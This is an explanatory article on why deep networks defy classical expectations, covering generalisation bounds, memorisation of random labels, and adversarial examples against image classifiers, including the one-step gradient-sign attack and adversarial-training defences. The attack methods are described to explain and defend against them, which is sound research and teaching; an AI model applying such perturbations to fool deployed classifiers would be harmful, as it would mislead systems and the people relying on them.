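# Unintuitive properties of deep neural networks and the gap between engineering success and scientific understanding

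## What is a deep neural network, and what did theory lead people to expect of it?

A deep neural network is a computer program whose output depends mainly on a large set of numbers. An automatic procedure called training sets these numbers by adjusting them repeatedly until the program does well on a collection of examples. These programs recognise faces, translate between languages and write chatbots' replies. "Deep" refers to the number of processing stages between input and output, and the field that builds such programs is called deep learning.

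Much of the field's progress has come from trial and error, and its theory lags behind its practice. In *When the state of the art is ahead of the state of understanding*, Serrà (2019) listed "unintuitive properties" of deep networks that illustrate this gap. Networks make gross errors on images that look unchanged to a person. They memorise easily. Engineers can sometimes shrink a trained network a hundredfold with little loss of performance, which raises the question of why it had to be large in the first place. A network that goes on to learn a second task may forget the first one entirely. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) still described present understanding as "primitive", even though they are optimistic about where it is heading.

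### Layers, weights and training

The basic operation is simple. A layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a fixed function, for instance one that replaces negative values with zero. The output is another list of numbers, which becomes the input of the next layer. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, write the whole arrangement as

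f(x; θ) = σ_L(W_L σ_{L−1}(W_{L−1} ⋯ σ_1(W_1 x) ⋯ ))

where x is the input (the brightness of each pixel, say), each W is a table of weights, each σ is a fixed function, L is the number of layers, and θ stands for all the weights together. Practitioners also call the weights parameters. The fixed functions matter, because without them any stack of layers would reduce to a single multiplication.

Even a network that is very small by current standards has tens of thousands of parameters. A network that classifies handwritten digits might take 784 pixels as input, pass them through one intermediate ("hidden") layer of 100 units, and output a score for each of the ten digits. Each hidden unit has 784 weights and a constant, and each output has 100 weights and a constant, for a total of 79,510 parameters.

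Training needs a measure of failure. The loss is a number that grows as the network's outputs move away from the right answers, and training tries to reduce it by gradient descent. The gradient records, for each parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter grew slightly. One step of training moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

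Here L(θ) is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, and η is the step size. People usually picture training as a walk downhill through a landscape, where each position is a setting of the parameters and the height is the loss. In practice, engineers estimate the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent.

A language model is a network that engineers train in this way on text. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token that could come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is always the next token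 in it. To generate text, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and repeats. After this training, developers refine the model in a stage called post-training. Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international scientific assessment, attributes a growing share of recent improvements to this stage.

Simon and colleagues list four ingredients that a network's designers choose: the architecture (the arrangement of layers), the data, the task as the loss expresses it, and the learning rule together with its starting point. The list includes no rules for telling cats from dogs and no rules of grammar. Training finds the parameters, which contain whatever method the finished network uses. Designers can read every parameter and still not know what that method is. This is why a network that people built deliberately can behave in ways they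 never intended.

### Fitting the data and predicting new data

Training error is the share of the training examples that a network gets wrong. Test error is the share it gets wrong among examples not used in any part of training. Test error estimates the true error, which is the error rate over all the data the same source could produce. A network generalises when its true error is low. Low training error does not guarantee this, since a lookup table of the training examples would also have zero training error.

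Networks that fit their training data equally well can differ widely in accuracy on new data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. One was a small version of Inception, an architecture designed for images, with 1,649,402 parameters. Another was a plain network of three 512-unit layers with 1,735,178 parameters. Without random cropping of the images or a penalty on large weights, both classified every training image correctly. On new images, Inception classified 85.75% correctly and the plain network 52.39%. Neither size nor training error explains this difference, because the networks were close in size and had identical training errors.

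### Small changes and many valleys

What counts as unintuitive depends on who is surprised. Here the word describes a finding that contradicts an expectation people had already stated and had definite reasons to hold. Four such expectations matter most for deep networks, and some had much better support than others.

One expectation is that a network gives nearby inputs the same answer. If it classifies a photograph correctly, it should also classify a copy in which every pixel has shifted by an invisible amount. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues stated and tested this assumption in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). It rests mostly on common sense about images, and on the observation that a network with low test error already copes with plenty of variation. The mathematics doesn't guarantee it. A network is continuous, but its response can still be very steep, because each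 layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. The standard limit on this stretching for the whole network is the product of the limits for the layers (Neyshabur, *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, 2017), so ten layers that can each double a difference could together multiply it by 1,024.

Theory also led people to expect training to be difficult. Finding the lowest point of a loss is easy if the loss is convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped, because every downhill path ends at the same bottom. The loss of a deep network is not convex. It can have many local minima (valleys whose floors lie above the lowest point) and saddle points (flat places where the ground rises in some directions and falls in others). *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023) describes the classical worry that gradient descent, which uses only the local slope, will get stuck,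 and that there is no general reason why the place where it stops should give useful performance. Complexity theory gives another reason to expect difficulty. Neyshabur notes that minimising the training error is NP-hard even for a network with three hidden units, so no known efficient method solves every case.

Yet for many problems, plain gradient descent easily brings the training loss to zero, according to *Stuck in a What?* (2016). This is compatible with the hardness result, which concerns the worst case, because real photographs are presumably not the worst case. But that does not explain why training succeeds.

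Later work has explained part of this. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, found a path from the starting point of training to the solution along which the loss falls smoothly, with no barrier. The route training actually took did meet obstacles, such as a ravine that bent its course, but they found no evidence that local minima or saddle points had slowed it. *The loss surface of deep and wide neural networks* (2017) proves that almost all local minima are as low as the lowest point if the network has a squared loss, a smooth type of activation function, and one layer with more units than there are training examples, with no later layer wider than the one before it. For CIFAR-10, that would mean a layer of more than 50,000 units. The paper describes this condition as strong, and ordinary networks for such data do not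 meet it.

Bartlett and colleagues conjecture a general principle behind such results. If each training example is a constraint and each parameter a free variable, then a network with many more variables than constraints has many solutions that fit the training data perfectly, and a local search is likely to find one. Extra parameters would then make training easier. They add that this would have looked "completely foolish" under classical learning theory, which predicted that a model with so many parameters would fail on new data.

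### The price of flexibility

People expected this failure because models are chosen by their training error, and with enough candidates, one will fit by luck. Similarly, if 1,000 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, the chance that at least one of them gets all ten right is about 62%, but a perfect score wouldn't show that the person can predict coin tosses.

The simplest theorem of learning theory puts a number on this. Let H be a finite set of hypotheses (candidate models), |H| the number of them, and n the number of training examples, which must be independent draws from one source. Neyshabur derives the result in two steps. For a single hypothesis fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability that the true error exceeds the training error by t or more at no more than e^(−2nt²). Training, however, picks its hypothesis after the data are in, so the guarantee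 has to cover every candidate at once, and adding up the individual probabilities gives at most |H| e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for t yields the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in H satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √[ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ]

The added term grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with the number of examples.

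A computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits, so every deployed network belongs to a finite set H, as Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. The theorem therefore applies, although H would be infinite if parameters were continuous. A network with one million 32-bit parameters has 2 to the power 32,000,000 possible settings, so ln|H| is 32,000,000 × 0.693, or about 22.2 million. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) adds 3. With 50,000 training images, 2n is 100,000, so dividing the sum by 2n gives 221.8, and the square root is about 14.9.

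So the theorem guarantees that the error rate is at most the training error plus 1,490 percentage points. An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so the guarantee is empty. Theorists call such a bound vacuous; *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) gives the example of a guarantee that a digit classifier will err less than 500% of the time. With 50,000 images, the network would have to be cut to about 4,500 parameters to bring the added term below 1. If it kept its million parameters, it would need about 1.1 billion images to bring the term down to 0.1. For the Inception network above, the same calculation gives an added term of 19.1, while the measured gap between training and test error is 0.14.

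The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls counting settings too crude a way to measure the flexibility of real networks. It keeps the method's central idea, that a class of models generalises when it cannot produce too many different patterns of labels for the amount of data. A finer measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of examples that a class of models can label in every possible way. For common networks, it also grows with the number of parameters, so it gives no useful guarantee for them either.

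These theorems set an upper limit on the error, so a vacuous bound does not predict failure. As Neal (2019) points out in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, showing that a large network must do badly would require a lower limit. People came to expect failure partly because of the advice in textbooks. One that Neal quotes admits that the VC bound is loose but argues that it tends to be equally loose for different models, and so can still be used to compare them. By that reasoning, the model with more capacity is the worse choice. Another standard text, by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, warns that a model which makes no mistakes on its training examples is "overfit" and can usually be expected to do badly on new ones. A model able to fit anything, including noise, was the extreme case of what students learned to avoid. Zhang and colleagues later showed that successful image networks are models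 of this kind.

The remaining expectation describes what happens as a model grows. Imagine drawing many training sets from the same source and fitting a model to each. Bias is the distance between the average of those fitted models and the truth; variance is how much they scatter around their average. For squared error the expected error is an exact sum of squared bias, variance, and noise that no model can remove. A straight line fitted to points from a wave has high bias, because no line is a wave. A very wiggly curve through every point has low bias and high variance, since a fresh sample of points would give a quite different curve. If bias falls and variance rises with size, test error first falls and then rises, tracing a U, and the designer's job is to find what Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, call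 the "sweet spot" at the bottom. (Their own paper extends the curve to the right, where the error falls a second time.)

Seven of the textbooks that Neal surveyed teach this trade-off. The evidence for it is good for several older methods, but it was weak for neural networks from the start. Geman and colleagues, whose 1992 paper popularized the idea in machine learning, found clear U-shaped curves for two simpler methods. In their neural network experiments, the variance dipped for the largest networks, which they attributed to convergence problems and early stopping. The arithmetic doesn't require a trade-off either, because both terms in the sum can fall together.

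*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) goes further and argues that the expectations about flexibility were always mistaken. Decades-old theorems allow a huge set of hypotheses, provided that some are treated as more likely than others beforehand. The bound above is the case in which all are treated as equally likely. On this view, networks contradicted a rule of thumb but not the best theory available. That may well be right about the theory. But Wilson also grants that the textbooks give the warning and that the opposing view is "quite mainstream", so people did hold the expectation, and they used it to choose the sizes of their models.

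## Why can a change too small to see make a network give the wrong answer?

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that, contrary to expectation, a network can give different answers to nearly identical inputs. They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, classified correctly, and changed the pixels so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference. AlexNet then labelled the altered photographs "ostrich". The researchers had picked these examples at random, and they report finding such a change for every image they tried, on every network they studied.

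An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a network gets it wrong. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the usual formal definition. Let f be a classifier, x an input, δ a change to it, and ε a limit on the size of the change. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if

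‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

while the true class stays the same. An attack can also be targeted, in which case f(x + δ) has to equal one particular wrong label. The bars ‖ ‖ stand for a measure of size, and two are common. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it permits a large change to a few pixels or a tiny one to many.

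Without the clause about the true class, a photograph of a dog repainted as a cat would meet the definition. Nobody can compute the true class of a real image, so researchers choose an ε small enough that a person would still give the original answer. The change can still be visible. Some well-known experiments on handwritten digits use changes that anyone can see but that do not make the digits hard to read.

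### How the changes were found, and how far they carry over

The search resembles training, except that it adjusts the image's pixels and keeps the network's parameters fixed. For an image x and a chosen wrong label, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would make the network give that label, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. Solving this problem exactly is generally infeasible for a deep network, so they used a standard optimisation method to reduce a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss on the wrong label.

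On AlexNet the average change was 0.0065 per pixel (a root mean square), which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of two small networks to zero. Random noise did far less harm, so the direction of a change matters much more than its size. With noise of standard deviation 1, which left the digits hardly readable, a network still classified 51% of them correctly.

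To test whether each network has its own accidental weak spots, the researchers split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. They then tested adversarial examples built against one network on the others. A network with a different design, trained on the same half, got 26.2% of them wrong. A network with the same design, trained on the other half, got 5.9% wrong, against 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When the researchers enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, the two networks' error rates rose to 98% and 43% respectively, while noise of that size still caused errors on fewer than 3% of the images. Adversarial examples built against one network can therefore fool others. Researchers call this transfer, and any explanation of adversarial examples has to account for it.

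Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial examples might be so rare that a test set almost never contains one, yet so densely scattered that one lies near almost every image, as a rational number lies near every real number. They also calculated limits on how much each of AlexNet's eight main layers can magnify a change in its input, and these multiply to about 790,000. A limit that high allows adversarial examples but does not show that they exist, and as they acknowledged, it does not explain why the examples transfer between networks.

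Their paper also reported a surprising result about the units inside a network. Earlier researchers had tried to find out what a unit responds to by collecting the images that activate it most. These images often had something in common, such as a round stroke at the bottom of a digit. Szegedy and colleagues did the same for random combinations of units, and the images had just as much in common. They concluded that meaning lies in the whole space of a layer's activity, and that single units are no more meaningful than random combinations of them.

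The evidence came from looking at rows of pictures. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, written for a university reading group, reasonably objects that people are very good at finding themes in random collections, so we would want to know how much meaning they would find in a random set of images. Without that comparison, the finding could reflect the viewers as much as the network. The idea that a network stores its features as combinations of units has nevertheless lasted, and one of the explanations of adversarial examples below uses it.

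### Many small pushes in the same direction

Early explanations blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the networks are too linear. Their argument begins with a model that has no layers at all, only a weighted sum of its inputs. If w is the list of weights, the output for an image x is w·x, the sum of each pixel times its weight. Adding a change δ to the image gives

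w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ

Suppose no pixel may change by more than ε. The attacker increases the output most by adding ε to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every pixel with a negative weight. Each pixel's change then adds ε times the size of its weight to the output, so the output rises by ε times the sum of |w|.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers. Suppose a network takes a weighted sum of these inputs, every weight has size 0.01, and each input changes by 1/255, a single brightness step. If each change has the same sign as its weight, the sum shifts by 150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or about 5.9. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the contributions cancel. The typical shift then grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, and is about 0.015. The aligned change shifts the sum 388 times as far, although both alter every pixel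 by the same amount.

Suppose the output is the natural logarithm of the odds that the picture shows a cat and not a dog. A shift of 5.9 toward the dog would then lower the probability of a cat from 95% to about 5%. The random change would move the probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

This calculation leaves out the extra evidence for the right answer that a larger image can give the model. To change the answer, the shift has to be large compared with the usual size of the output, and having more pixels does not guarantee that. The calculation shows that small changes can add up, but researchers have to measure whether they add up to enough in a given model.

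Deep networks are not linear, but engineers build them from parts that behave almost linearly over much of their range, because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that an attack designed for a linear model should therefore work on them too. They calculated how the loss changes with each pixel and moved every pixel by ε in the direction that raises it:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

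Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, whereas training uses the gradient with respect to the parameters. The method takes one step in a straight line. If the loss curved sharply near ordinary images, such a step should often fail to cause a wrong answer.

In "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", small changes designed to cause errors usually succeeded. In the best-known example, the image network GoogLeNet labeled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then labeled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a change of 0.007 per pixel. On MNIST, with changes of up to a quarter of the brightness range, a deep network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The error rate of a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. The linear result may be the most informative, because it shows that a classifier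 doesn't have to be deep to be fooled this way.

The linear account also offers an explanation of transfer. If an attack only has to point in roughly the right direction, and networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, then one attack should work on many of them. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* traced the line along which an attack moves an image and found that the errors came in long continuous stretches, which counts against the picture of scattered pockets. It also found that when a deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and a much less linear model. The paper did not claim that linearity explained every shared error.

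The paper also tested whether averaging the predictions of several networks would cancel out each one's quirks. An ensemble of twelve networks still misclassified 91.1% of the examples designed to fool the whole ensemble. Training on images with random noise barely helped either, because random noise almost never points in the harmful direction.

Training on adversarial examples themselves did help. This method, adversarial training, is still the most widely studied defence. Its goal is to find parameters θ that minimise the average, over the training examples, of

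max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ)

where y is the correct label. At each step, a program looks for the change that raises the loss most for the network as it currently is, and training then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed image. The attack is thus rebuilt again and again as the network improves. Szegedy and colleagues had tried a version of this, but their search was too slow for extensive use. With the one-step attack it became practical, and the digit network's error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the network did still make a mistake, its average confidence was 81.4%.

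### Patterns that people do not use

Linearity explains how a tiny change can have a large effect, but not why a network should be so sensitive to patterns that mean nothing to a person. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these patterns carry real information about the right answer.

They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if its value tends to agree with the label, so that the average of y · f(x) is positive (f now stands for the feature and y for the label). It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input. A useful feature that isn't robust is called non-robust. The shape of an ear might be a robust feature of cats. A faint texture that occurs slightly more often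 in photographs of cats could be just as useful, but a small change can erase it or replace it with the texture typical of dogs. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favour the ear over the texture.

In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took the CIFAR-10 training photographs and chose a new class for each. They altered each photograph slightly so that a standard network assigned it to the new class, then changed its label to match. To a person, the photographs look wrongly labelled, with dogs marked "cat" and ships marked "frog". They trained a new network on this collection and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

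When the researchers had chosen the new classes at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. If the changes were meaningless quirks of the first network, the new one should have done no better than guessing, which gives 10% with ten classes.

The altered images might show faint but robust signs of their new class, and Gabriel Goh found that these could account for a small amount of the accuracy. A second version of the experiment addresses this problem better by choosing the new class from the old one by a fixed rule, so that every dog, for example, became a cat. Anything the network learned from the visible content would then lead it to the wrong answer on ordinary photographs, yet it still classified 43.7% of them correctly.

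On this view, attacks transfer because networks that learn from similar photographs pick up similar non-robust features, so one attack can alter those features for all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned the most from these images were also the ones most often fooled by attacks on the original network, as this view predicts.

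The experiment shows that useful non-robust features exist and that networks can learn them, but not that every adversarial example depends on them. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not, and a network trained on those fails to learn anything general. They also fail to transfer to other networks, which fits the account of transfer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the interpretation on different grounds, questioning whether features extracted from trained classifiers are truly useful.

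Ilyas and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are a "human phenomenon", because people chose the measure of similarity by which the changes count as small. They have a point, since human vision does well in these tests partly because the tests use changes that people ignore. Nobody can compute the gradient of a human visual system, so the search that finds a network's weaknesses has no direct equivalent for people. Their success on images built to fool networks therefore does not prove that they have no such weaknesses. The experiments do show that people and networks are sensitive to different things. For example, a network correctly identified half of the noisy digits that people could hardly read. The reading-group notes also describe images, produced by Nguyen and colleagues, that look like static or abstract patterns to a person but that networks labelled as familiar objects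 with at least 99.6% certainty.

### More features than dimensions

A more recent explanation is meant to describe what happens inside the network when an attack succeeds, which neither of these accounts does. It uses an idea from mechanistic interpretability, the study of trained models through their internal activity. The idea is that a network represents a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activity, and has more features to represent than the layer has dimensions.

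A space of 500 dimensions has room for at most 500 directions that are exactly perpendicular, but for far more that are nearly so. A layer can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Image classifiers might need it. Stevinson and colleagues point out that ResNet-18, a common design, computes scores for 1,000 classes from a layer of 512 numbers, so the directions for the classes cannot all be perpendicular.

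The overlap has a cost. Write vⱼ for the direction of feature j, scaled to length one, and aⱼ for how active the feature is. If h is the activity of the whole layer, then reading off feature j gives

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all the other features i

The first term is the signal for feature j. The sum is interference. Every other active feature adds to it in proportion to its overlap with feature j. On ordinary inputs most features are inactive, so the sum is small, and the network can learn to filter out anything below a threshold.

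An attacker can make the contributions add up. Suppose that 400 features each overlap with the target by 0.05, and that a change to the image activates each of them by 0.1. Each feature then contributes only 0.005. With random signs, the contributions would typically sum to about 0.1, but if the attacker makes all the signs agree, they sum to 2. The linear account uses the same arithmetic for pixels instead of features. The attack can also repeat at each layer, because the false activity in one layer becomes the input of the next.

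*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first connected superposition with adversarial examples. In very small networks, vulnerability to them rose with the number of features per dimension. The paper does not claim that superposition explains adversarial examples in practice.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended this idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Their toy network compresses 100 numbers, each representing one feature, into 20 dimensions and then tries to reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition by varying how often features were active together in the data. When features are rarely active together, overlap does little harm on average, so training packs in more of them. Across 30 networks, those with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, apart from a dip where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Making networks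 more robust through adversarial training also reduced the number of features per dimension. In one pair of models they compared closely, the ordinarily trained network had about twice as much interference as the robust one.

Gorton and Lewis then turned to ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They could test whether adversarial training changes superposition, but not whether changing superposition affects robustness, because nobody knows how to adjust superposition in a full-sized network. They also could not measure it directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders, networks that try to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of active features. More superposition should make the rebuilding less accurate. The activity of networks with stronger adversarial training was easier to rebuild, which suggests that these networks had less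 superposition. Adversarial images also activated more features. In the last stage of the network, ordinary images activated about 126 features on average, compared with about 351 for images from a strong multi-step attack and 128 for images from the one-step attack. Gorton and Lewis suggest that multi-step attacks are better at exploiting the accumulated interference.

Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they relied on proxies, that other causes may be at work in real networks, and that they could not estimate how much of the vulnerability is due to superposition. They also write that they know of no other reason why robust networks should be easier to rebuild. This is weak support for superposition as the cause, since adversarial training changes a great deal about a network and could simplify its activity in ways that have little to do with overlap.

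Stevinson and colleagues designed a toy task in which the correct class can always be computed. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the right answer is the class with the most total evidence. They could therefore tell whether a change to the input had caused a real error or had altered the correct answer. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. When it had fewer dimensions than classes, attacks succeeded. With the number of dimensions held fixed, each increase in the number of classes made the network more vulnerable.

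They also tested whether attacks on one network worked on another. When the input features were unrelated to one another, networks with different random starting points arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks carried over. When the features occurred together in a strong, regular pattern, that pattern led the networks to nearly the same arrangement. This gave them similar weaknesses, and 98% of attacks carried over.

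The evidence from real image classifiers is more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues used the final layer's weights to predict which other classes' scores an attack would change as it moved an image from its original class to the wrong one. With the ten CIFAR-10 classes compressed into two dimensions, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.89, compared with 0.16 in ten dimensions. But the two-dimensional network classified only 58.7% of ordinary images correctly, so the strongest support comes from a network too inaccurate for practical use. A stronger penalty on large weights also raised the correlation, from 0.14 to 0.79, because it led the network to use fewer dimensions than were available. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

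*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces overlap between features by making the network drop its non-robust ones, which leaves fewer to store. Elimadi tested this on the same kind of toy network, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Thirty of the features were strong and 70 were weak, with the weak ones standing for non-robust features. After adversarial training, the network had dropped exactly those 70 at every setting in the range studied. Ordinary training dropped none at two of the four settings.

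The design made this exact match likely. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the loss was a squared error, so losing a strong feature increased the loss about 900 times as much as losing a weak one. The task was also to reconstruct the input rather than predict labels, whereas the features that Ilyas and colleagues studied matter because they help with classification. Elimadi calls the construction an approximation and says the next step is to test real networks.

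These accounts are largely compatible. Linearity describes how small effects accumulate, non-robust features describe what in the data a network responds to, and superposition describes how the network stores it. But they disagree about where the weakness comes from. Ilyas and colleagues argue that a feature is brittle because of how it appears in the data. For Stevinson and colleagues, the same feature could be robust in a network that stores it separately and brittle in one that makes it overlap with others. Gorton and Lewis accordingly interpret the relabelling experiment as showing that the new network learns from interfering combinations of useful features in the altered images. Varying superposition in a full-sized network without changing the data could help settle the matter, but nobody yet has a method for doing that.

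### What robustness costs

Defences are hard to evaluate because a network may withstand one attack and fail against a better one. Its measured accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper estimate. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, was set up because thousands of papers had left it unclear which defences worked. It tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, and also accepts results from attacks designed to break a particular model.

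*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the leaderboard's results with the accuracy of ordinary networks. The table gives the most robust model on each standard test. The limits in the second column apply to every pixel, on a scale where 255 is the full range of brightness.

| Test | Largest change | Accuracy under attack | Same model, unaltered images | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
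| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so someone may have published a better result elsewhere. But more than ten years after the discovery, an attacker can still make the leaderboard's top CIFAR-10 model fail on about 18% of the test images, in addition to those it already gets wrong, with changes that leave the pictures easy to recognise. The scores cover only one kind of change, and a network that resists small shifts in brightness may still fail on blurred images or on photographs from a different source.

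The last two columns overstate the loss of ordinary accuracy, because the best ordinary models often have different designs. Where Bunzel could find an ordinary network with exactly the same design, the average loss was 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. For a company that expects few attacks, a loss of that size could easily outweigh the benefit. Adversarial training also takes more computation, because a program has to construct new attacks throughout training.

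Both of the later explanations predict that making a network robust lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. If non-robust features help with ordinary images, a network that must ignore them has less information to use. If robustness requires less superposition, the network can store fewer features. But neither explanation shows that the loss is unavoidable for every task. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple problem in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, and only adversarial training finds it. In the 2014 experiments, adversarial training even lowered a large network's error rate on unaltered handwritten digits from 1.14% to about 0.78%.

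## How can a network that is able to memorise random labels still learn general rules?

In 2016, Zhang and colleagues trained image networks on photographs with random labels, and the networks learned nearly all of the labels. Networks of the same design, trained in the same way on the real labels, classified most new photographs correctly. This was contrary to the textbook expectation that a model flexible enough to fit noise would probably do badly on new data. So the capacity to memorise does not prevent a network from learning general rules, but these results do not explain why training produces the rules when it could have produced a memorised list.

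### Training on labels that mean nothing

The researchers trained small versions of Inception and AlexNet on CIFAR-10, along with two plain networks that had one and three hidden layers of 512 units. They also trained a full-sized Inception on ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. For the main test, they replaced every training label with a random class and kept these labels fixed. Nothing in a photograph predicts a random label, so a network can only lower its training error by memorising which label goes with which picture.

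| Network (CIFAR-10) | Real labels, new images, with regularisation | Real labels, new images, without | Random labels, training images | Random labels, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 89.05% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 81.22% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain, three hidden layers | 53.35% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Plain, one hidden layer | 50.39% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

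All figures are accuracies. With ten classes, guessing gives 10%, so the networks trained on random labels had learned nothing that helped with new images. On ImageNet, Inception learned 95.20% of the random labels but classified only 0.11% of new images correctly, about the same as the 0.1% expected from guessing.

Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true ones, with the same settings. Zhang and colleagues had expected it to fail or slow down sharply because there was nothing to learn. The networks still fitted the data when the researchers shuffled each picture's pixels in a different random order or replaced the pictures with random noise. The networks started fitting noise images sooner than real photographs with random labels. The researchers suggest that this is because noise images differ from one another more than photographs of the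 same kind of object do.

They also tried randomising only some of the labels. The networks fitted the training set perfectly every time, and their error on new images rose steadily to 90% as the share of random labels increased. The networks had thus learned whatever regularity was left in the data and memorised the rest.

Networks can learn general rules from real labels even without regularisation, which is any measure that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. Zhang and colleagues tested random changes to the training images, such as cropping; weight decay, which penalises large weights; and dropout, which switches off random units during training. (The plain networks in the table had only weight decay.) On CIFAR-10, removing these measures lowered accuracy on unseen images by at most about five percentage points. On ImageNet, accuracy fell further, from 77.84%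 to 59.80%, but a network that gets 60% right among 1,000 classes has clearly learned something general. Regularisation did not reliably stop memorisation either. With both dropout and weight decay, the ImageNet network still learned 91.18% of the random labels. The one exception was AlexNet with weight decay, which failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10.

### Why the range of possible fits cannot explain the result

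Inception made no errors on its training images with either set of labels. Its error on new images was about 14% with real labels and 90% with random ones. Suppose a theorem limits the gap between training error and true error using only the network's design and the number of examples. It has to hold for both sets of labels, so it has to allow a gap of 90 percentage points and cannot explain why the gap was 14 points with the real labels.

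This argument applies to the VC dimension and also to a finer measure, Rademacher complexity, which is almost a description of the experiment. For two classes, labelled +1 and −1, it is

average over random labels σ of [ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

where h(xᵢ) is the answer that model h gives for example i. The sum measures how well the best available model agrees with random labels. If some model in H can match any labels, the value is 1, and the resulting bound is vacuous. Uniform stability, another classical tool, measures how much the result of training could change if someone swapped a single training example. It takes no account of how the labels relate to the images, so it cannot distinguish real labels from random ones.

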